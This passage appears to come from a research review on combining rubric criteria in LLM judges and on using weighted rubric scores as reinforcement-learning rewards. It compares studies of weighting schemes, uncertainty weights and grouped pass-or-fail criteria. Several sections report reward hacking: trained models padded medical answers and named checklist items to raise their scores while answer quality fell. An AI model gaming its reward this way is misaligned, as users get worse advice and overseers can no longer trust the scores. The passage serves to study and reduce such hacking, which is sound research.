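*From Structure to Validity* (October 2026) appears to contradict the results on weights. It uses expert criteria from RubricBench to compare a flat list with a tree, which puts related criteria on the same branch. A formula can then combine the criteria within each branch before combining the branches. The paper also tests correlation-based weights on both the list and the tree.

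| Aggregation | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 73.20% | 73.00% |
| Tree | 72.60% | 71.33% |
| Flat list, correlation-based weights | 72.20% | 73.27% |
| Tree, correlation-based weights | 72.53% | 71.33% |

Correlation-based weights lowered accuracy by a point with one judge and raised it by 0.27 points with the other. The reported fractions are consistent with a set of 750 pairs, which would make the gain two pairs. The tree lowered accuracy with both judges. The researchers conclude that elaborate aggregation adds little after the verdicts have been given, and that the design of the criteria matters more.

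But the flat list, as noted earlier, already used importance scores, so the experiment only compares one kind of unequal weighting with others.

Read that way, the result fits the larger comparison quite well. On RubricBench, *Not All Criteria Matter* reports that correlation-based weights score 0.9 points higher than equal weights, and coarse importance levels score 1.1 points higher. The two kinds of weights differ by only 0.2 points, so we should expect little change from swapping one for the other. It is likely that some sensible departure from equal weights helps a little, and that further refinements are hard to detect with a few hundred pairs.

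Showing the judge each criterion together with its branch of the tree made it 0.5 to 4.3 points better at identifying exactly which criteria an answer violated, though the tree did not improve the summed score.

### Are the heavily weighted verdicts reliable?

A large weight magnifies errors in the verdict it multiplies. If judges were least reliable on the most important criteria, weighting could do harm even with perfectly chosen weights. Rao and Callison-Burch have some evidence on this from ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research. Experts gave each of its 931 criteria a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (supporting) or 3 (core). Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, checked reports by three research agents against these criteria.

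| Weight | Verdicts compared | Agreement between the judges | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, nice to have | 990 | 74.2% | 0.48 |
| 2, supporting | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.57 |
| 3, core | 381 | 80.8% | 0.53 |

The judges agreed least on the optional criteria and about equally on the other two groups, so the weights shift influence toward slightly more reproducible verdicts. The average agreement rate is 79.5% when each criterion counts according to its weight, compared with 78.5% when all criteria count the same.

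The pattern was less clear for Google's agent, the best of the three. Raw agreement on its reports was still higher for core criteria than for optional ones (77.2% against 73.0%), but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower (0.31 against 0.42). By that measure, the core verdicts were less reliable than the optional ones.

These figures measure how often two AI judges agreed with each other, not with people, and both judges can make the same mistake. The judges also differed systematically. In 452 of their 600 disagreements, Gemini accepted something that Claude rejected.

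### Weights based on uncertainty

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* addresses which verdicts we can trust rather than which criteria matter. Its method, conformal weighting, gives less weight to a verdict that changes when the question to the judge is reworded.

The judge checks each criterion six times, each time with a different wording of the same instructions. Suppose it returns "met" four times and "not met" twice. The average is 0.67, which is 0.33 away from the majority verdict of "met", or 1. The method then measures how far the averages for about 2,000 earlier verdicts were from their known correct labels. The raw weight is, almost exactly, the share of those earlier averages that were at least 0.33 away from the correct label. If that share is 12%, the weight is 0.12. A unanimous verdict always has a raw weight of 1. A program then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

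If new verdicts resemble the labeled ones, this construction guarantees that the chance that a verdict is correct and still gets a raw weight of 0.1 or less is at most 10%. The same holds for any other level. The labeled verdicts came from 200 prompts that were not in the test sets, so the weights did not depend on the test labels.

The full method also replaces the judge's verdict with a majority vote, which could improve accuracy by itself. A reduced version isolates the effect of the weights by keeping the original verdicts. It sets the weights using just two wordings of each question, so verdicts that flip when the question is rephrased count for less. This table shows the reduced version's gains over equal weights in percentage points.

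| Judge | RubricBench | ResearchQA | RM-Bench | Chat-Hard | Precise-IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +1.1 | +1.5 | +2.9 | +3.1 | +9.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +1.9 | +5.7 | +2.3 | +1.6 | +3.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | +1.0 | +2.7 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +2.6 |

All fifteen changes are gains, with a median of 2.3 points. The largest gain probably reflects unstable verdicts, because DeepSeek gained 5.7 points on Precise-IF from the majority vote alone, with equal weights.

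These gains from uncertainty weights are not quite comparable with those from importance weights, which contain no information about the answer. An uncertainty weight depends on a second look at the answer, so the method uses two verdicts where equal weighting uses one, and some of its benefit comes from the extra verdict.

Uncertainty weights also depend on the answer, so two answers to the same question can have different weights. In the earlier example of the parent who asked about aspirin, the answer that recommended it outright scored 0.67 with equal weights, and it still does if the judge's verdicts are unanimous. Another answer also meets the other two criteria but only hints that some doctors avoid aspirin, and on the warning the judge says "not met" four times and "met" twice. If the weight of that verdict is 0.12, the answer scores 2/2.12, or 0.94, so it loses very little for failing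 the most important criterion because the judge was unsure.

Conformal weighting gives a smaller weight to criteria that the judge checks unreliably. Some leniency is reasonable when the judge may be wrong, but an essential criterion that is checked unreliably needs a larger weight, as shown in the theory section. Conformal weighting does well on benchmarks where unreliable verdicts mostly concern matters such as tone, but it could do badly where the most important criterion is also the hardest to check.

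## Training experiments that use weighted criteria as the reward

In tests on existing answers with the verdicts held fixed, scoring with sensible weights identified the better answer about two percentage points more often than scoring with equal weights. But training a model on the score changes its answers in ways that raise the score, so even a small fault in the scoring formula can do a lot of damage.

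### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, each answer earns a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward answers become more likely. The main studies below all use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, the model writes a set of answers, usually 8 or 16. A judge grades them against the rubric, and the overall score becomes the reward. The algorithm then computes

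advantage = (reward − average of the set) / standard deviation of the set

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

In training, a criterion's weight matters only relative to the weights of other criteria whose verdicts differ within the same set of answers. For the parent who asked about aspirin, the weights are 0.7 for the warning, 0.2 for when to see a doctor and 0.1 for fluids. If the model writes four answers that all say when to see a doctor but don't warn against aspirin, and only the first two recommend fluids, the rewards are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The advantages are then +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the model learns to recommend fluids but not to warn against aspirin. Cutting the weight of fluids to 0.01 would not help, because dividing by the standard deviation brings the advantages back to +1 and −1.

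A fixed test set can fail to reveal a fault in the scoring formula if few of its answers exploit that fault. Equal weights, for example, look harmless if the set has no wrong answers that gain points for a heading and a friendly closing. During training, the model keeps producing new answers, and the algorithm reinforces whatever the formula scores too highly. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model gets more reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure.

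### Importance levels in Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Language models used a reference answer to write a rubric for each prompt and labeled every criterion "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall". In the weighted sum, these labels have weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, respectively (0.9 for pitfalls in a later version).

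The medical rubrics average 7.5 criteria, and 31% of the criteria are essential. In a typical rubric, one essential criterion therefore has about 18% of the total weight, compared with 13% under equal weights. The prompt for writing medical rubrics defines an answer that omits an essential fact as invalid, but the formula can still give that answer 82% of the reward.

In the alternative, holistic scoring, the judge (GPT-4o-mini) reads the whole list of criteria and rates the answer from 1 to 10. The paper describes this method as passing the weights to the judge, but the instructions in the printed prompt never mention importance. They tell the judge to consider the criteria "holistically" and to give a lower score to a response that violates several of them, which seems closer to counting violations than to weighing them. The judge sees the importance levels only as labels at the start of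 each criterion, as in "Essential Criteria: Identifies…". This is a very weak form of in-prompt weighting, since the prompt doesn't explain how much each label should count.

In the first version of the paper, holistic scoring still produced models that performed better on 1,000 HealthBench conversations and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
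|---|---|---|
| One score, no rubric | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| One score, with reference answer | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Weighted sum, rubrics by o3-mini | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Weighted sum, rubrics by GPT-4o | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Holistic, rubrics by o3-mini | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Holistic, rubrics by GPT-4o | 31.9% | 36.6% |

The lead on HealthBench is notable because HealthBench scores answers with a weighted sum, which should favor a model trained on a weighted sum. The lead on GPQA is less certain, since repeated evaluations of the same model varied by up to five points. It may also have shrunk in the version Gunjal and colleagues published at ICLR 2026. In an automated summary of *Rubrics as Rewards*, the gaps in that version are 1.5 points on HealthBench and 0.7 on GPQA, although the summary's HealthBench figures don't quite match the improvement stated in the abstract.

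Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a judge balances the criteria better than fixed weights do, but the wording of the pitfall criteria could also explain their result. They state that pitfalls are phrased positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that meeting one earns credit. However, in the prompt they print for writing rubrics, they ask for pitfalls that describe a fault, such as "Does not mention identifying (B) as the correct answer". If criteria like this went into the sum with a positive weight, the formula rewarded mistakes, whereas a judge reading the whole list could have worked out what the pitfall meant.

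They also tested the importance levels directly, though only with the holistic judge. A model trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2% on HealthBench, and one trained without the weights scored 37.6%, so the labels in the prompt brought no measurable benefit. The judge may have recognized the important criteria without them, or it may have ignored the unexplained labels. Using only the essential criteria gave 35.6%, so including the less important ones helped. They didn't run a comparable test with the weighted sum, so we can't tell whether it did worse because of its weights or because of the separate verdicts.

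### Higher scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that training on a sum can go badly. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with rubrics of around 30 criteria and measured two outcomes. *Coverage* is the ordinary HealthBench score, which uses detailed criteria for each conversation, much like those in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both outcomes. Each result below for a trained model is the average of three training runs.

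| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of verdicts | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Grouped criteria, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Grouped criteria, rewritten | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points, cut appropriateness by more than half, and made the answers about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Under one of them, an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

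The researchers measured the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recording the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. This is another case of compensation, and the model could learn to exploit it over 300 rounds of training.

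Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged, so length alone does not explain the damage. A penalty for drifting away from the original model restored most of the appropriateness, but only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning.

The same kind of score did no such harm when researchers used it to select answers for fine-tuning. They trained the model on existing answers, each with the highest rubric score of six, and this raised appropriateness to 66.3 and coverage to about 35. A stronger model may have written those answers, which would also help. Still, choosing the best of six gives far less opportunity to exploit a scoring formula than hundreds of rounds of optimization.

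### Why reweighting did not help

The weights in the original rubrics were already unequal. In a rubric about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, for example, the quoted criteria have weights from 7 to 10. For the reweighted version, the researchers changed the weights by category and kept every criterion's wording:

- They tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical, 13.5% of the total.
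- They set the weight of formatting criteria (7.2%) and duplicates (11.3%) to zero.
- They gave criteria that reward needless tests (2.6%) a weight of −1.

Even with this large change, a model can still make up for failing critical criteria by meeting others. If all the categories had similar weights at the start and did not overlap, the critical criteria went from 13.5% to about 38% of the positive weight. In a rubric of 30 criteria, that is roughly four critical criteria with 9% each, so a model that failed all four could still get 62% of the reward.

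GRPO may have further reduced the effect of the new weights. If the model rarely gets the critical decision right, most sets of answers contain no correct decision, and tripling its weight changes nothing in those sets. *MetaRubric* (2026) shifts weight during training toward the kinds of criteria that the model keeps failing, which could help only if the model occasionally meets them.

A gate would stop the compensation more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. But if every answer in a set fails the gate, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did not test a gate on the critical criteria.

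The paper did, in effect, test one large weight by adding a criterion to every rubric requiring the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The criterion's weight works out to 17% to 33% of the new total. Adding it to the sum raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the criteria did. Some improvement was likely because the criterion closely matches the outcome measure, and the experiment can't separate the effect of its wording from that of its weight. But the result contradicts the paper's claim that only changes in aggregation help. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had already attributed a similar decline to rubrics that leave out important failures, and this result suggests that missing criteria are at least part of the problem.

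### Grouped pass-or-fail criteria

The paper's remedy is to sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and give one verdict per group. An answer earns a group's weight, which is the sum of its criteria's weights, only if it meets every criterion in the group. In the car accident example, a language model sorted 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing an emergency (total weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). It also rewrote each group as a paragraph that ends with a condition for failure. For instance, an answer fails the first group if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

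Grouping changes the reward for meeting only some of the criteria. Suppose a group has 40% of the total weight and contains four equally weighted criteria. In an ordinary sum, meeting one of them always adds 10 points out of 100. In a group, it adds, on average, 40 points multiplied by the chance that the other three are also met. If the model meets each of the others 90% of the time, independently, that is 29 points. If it meets them half the time, it is 5. The model therefore gains much more from meeting a criterion when it already meets the rest of the group reliably.

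High scores in some groups can still make up for failure in another. An answer about the accident that fails to recognize the emergency but passes everything else still gets 174 of 233 points, or 75%. The weights are also odd in that possible causes count twice as much as recognizing an emergency, apparently because the original rubric contained more points for them.

The improvement does not seem to come from the strict pass-or-fail rule. Appropriateness was 36.3 when the judge could give each group partial credit, and 36.9 when a single group contained the entire rubric. Holistic scoring with the original wording did as well. In all these methods, the judge considers related criteria together, and no formula adds up isolated verdicts. The paper does not print the holistic prompt, so it is unclear whether the judge saw the weights.

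*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues for separate verdicts because a holistic verdict hides progress on any single criterion, since changes on the others can cancel it. It therefore rewards one criterion at a time. The single-group version had a related problem, in that every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of its sets. Its coverage was also lower, at 33.5.

Grouping was less successful in science, where the researchers trained on the science rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues. These rubrics have fewer criteria and already use importance tiers. The researchers scored appropriateness on four general criteria, such as avoiding repetition and putting the main request first. Training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points. Rewritten groups recovered 7.5 of those points, while holistic scoring and grouping with the original wording each recovered at most 3.2. The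 researchers suggest that science criteria require real derivations, which are hard to judge in one long list. Rewritten groups also scored slightly lower than the sum on ResearchQA (61.1 against 62.9), where a good answer is supposed to be broad.

### Better weights on chat prompts

Training with weighted sums seems to have worked much better in *Not All Criteria Matter*, which trained three small models on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. All the rewards used the same AI-written criteria, judged by GPT-4.1-mini, and differed only in the weights. The table compares equal weights with weights derived from pairwise comparisons of importance. BiGGen Bench is scored out of 100. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard results are win rates against fixed sets of answers, corrected for length and style respectively.

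| Model | Test | Before training | Equal weights | Pairwise weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | BiGGen Bench | 59.2 | 61.5 | 64.8 |
| | AlpacaEval | 16.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| | Arena-Hard | 27.6 | 28.6 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BiGGen Bench | 69.0 | 71.8 | 73.8 |
| | AlpacaEval | 30.1 | 33.8 | 37.7 |
| | Arena-Hard | 53.4 | 56.9 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | BiGGen Bench | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.8 |
| | AlpacaEval | 42.1 | 43.7 | 46.4 |
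| | Arena-Hard | 72.3 | 74.2 | 75.2 |

Including the uncorrected win rates, pairwise weights beat equal ones in all 15 comparisons, by 1.0 to 4.6 points, averaging 2.9. The paper reports no repeated training runs or margins of error, so the smallest gains could be chance. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, three runs with the same reward ranged from 16.1 to 18.2 on a newer version of Arena-Hard. But a consistent lead across three models is unlikely to be chance.

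A more serious concern is that GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the trained models. If it gives directness more weight than most readers would, the models would be trained toward that preference and then scored higher for having learned it. This can't explain the whole benefit of weighting, because correlation-based weights, which ignore importance, also beat equal weights in 13 of the 15 comparisons.

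### Do the two studies conflict?

In one study, using a sum of criteria as the reward made medical answers much worse, and reweighting the criteria did not help. *Not All Criteria Matter* found that better weights made a sum more useful, but it compared sums only with each other and did not test holistic scoring or grouping. Fan and colleagues point out that choosing the weights and choosing how to combine the verdicts are separate decisions. Better weights can therefore improve a sum even when summing is the wrong way to combine the verdicts.

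The tasks also differ, and some results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* fit the other study quite well. Training a model on dialogue prompts with the summed reward raised its Arena-Hard score from 12.9 to 17.3. On writing prompts, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points. A summed reward appears to do less harm in chat and writing than in medicine, perhaps because extra material in a story or a casual answer is less likely to obscure an urgent decision.

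The source of the weights may also matter. GPT-4.1 compared the chat criteria for each prompt, whereas the medical study applied the same few multipliers to every rubric. The medical rubrics also had unequal weights to begin with. Neither study tested the other's weights, so we don't know whether weights from pairwise comparisons would have helped in medicine.

Finally, the same change could look good or bad depending on the outcome measure. On dialogue prompts, the sum lowered appropriateness by 7.1 points even as the Arena-Hard score rose. *Not All Criteria Matter* has no comparable measure of whether answers stay focused, but it reports win rates with and without a correction for length. With equal weights, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 12.5 points, from 27.8 to 40.3, before the correction, but by only 3.8 points after it. The trained model therefore probably wrote longer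 answers too, and the judge chose them more often.

The difference in the penalty for drifting from the original model is a less likely explanation. The chat study used a coefficient of 0.001, and in the medical study even a coefficient of 0.005 left appropriateness at 25.8.

### Who judged the outcomes

Physicians wrote the consensus criteria, but neither clinicians nor users graded the trained models' answers. In a separate check, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 against physicians' verdicts, while physicians scored 0.65 against one another. The model was weakest on criteria about complex responses, where it scored 0.45 and physicians scored 0.57.

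Appropriateness in the medical experiment also fell when other models were the judge, though the size of the fall depended on the judge. It fell from 33.7 to 14.4 with GPT-5.6-luna, and from 78.0 to 69.8 with a model from the same family as the training judge. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with an answer key, training on the sum lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 65.2% to 62.6%, while the larger Qwen3-8B's accuracy barely changed.

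In science, two judges that compared pairs of answers without a rubric disagreed even about whether training had improved the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the model trained on the sum in 262 of 300 pairs. GPT-5.6-luna had a consistent preference in 166 pairs and chose the untrained model in 151 of them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges differed on whether the extra material was worth reading.
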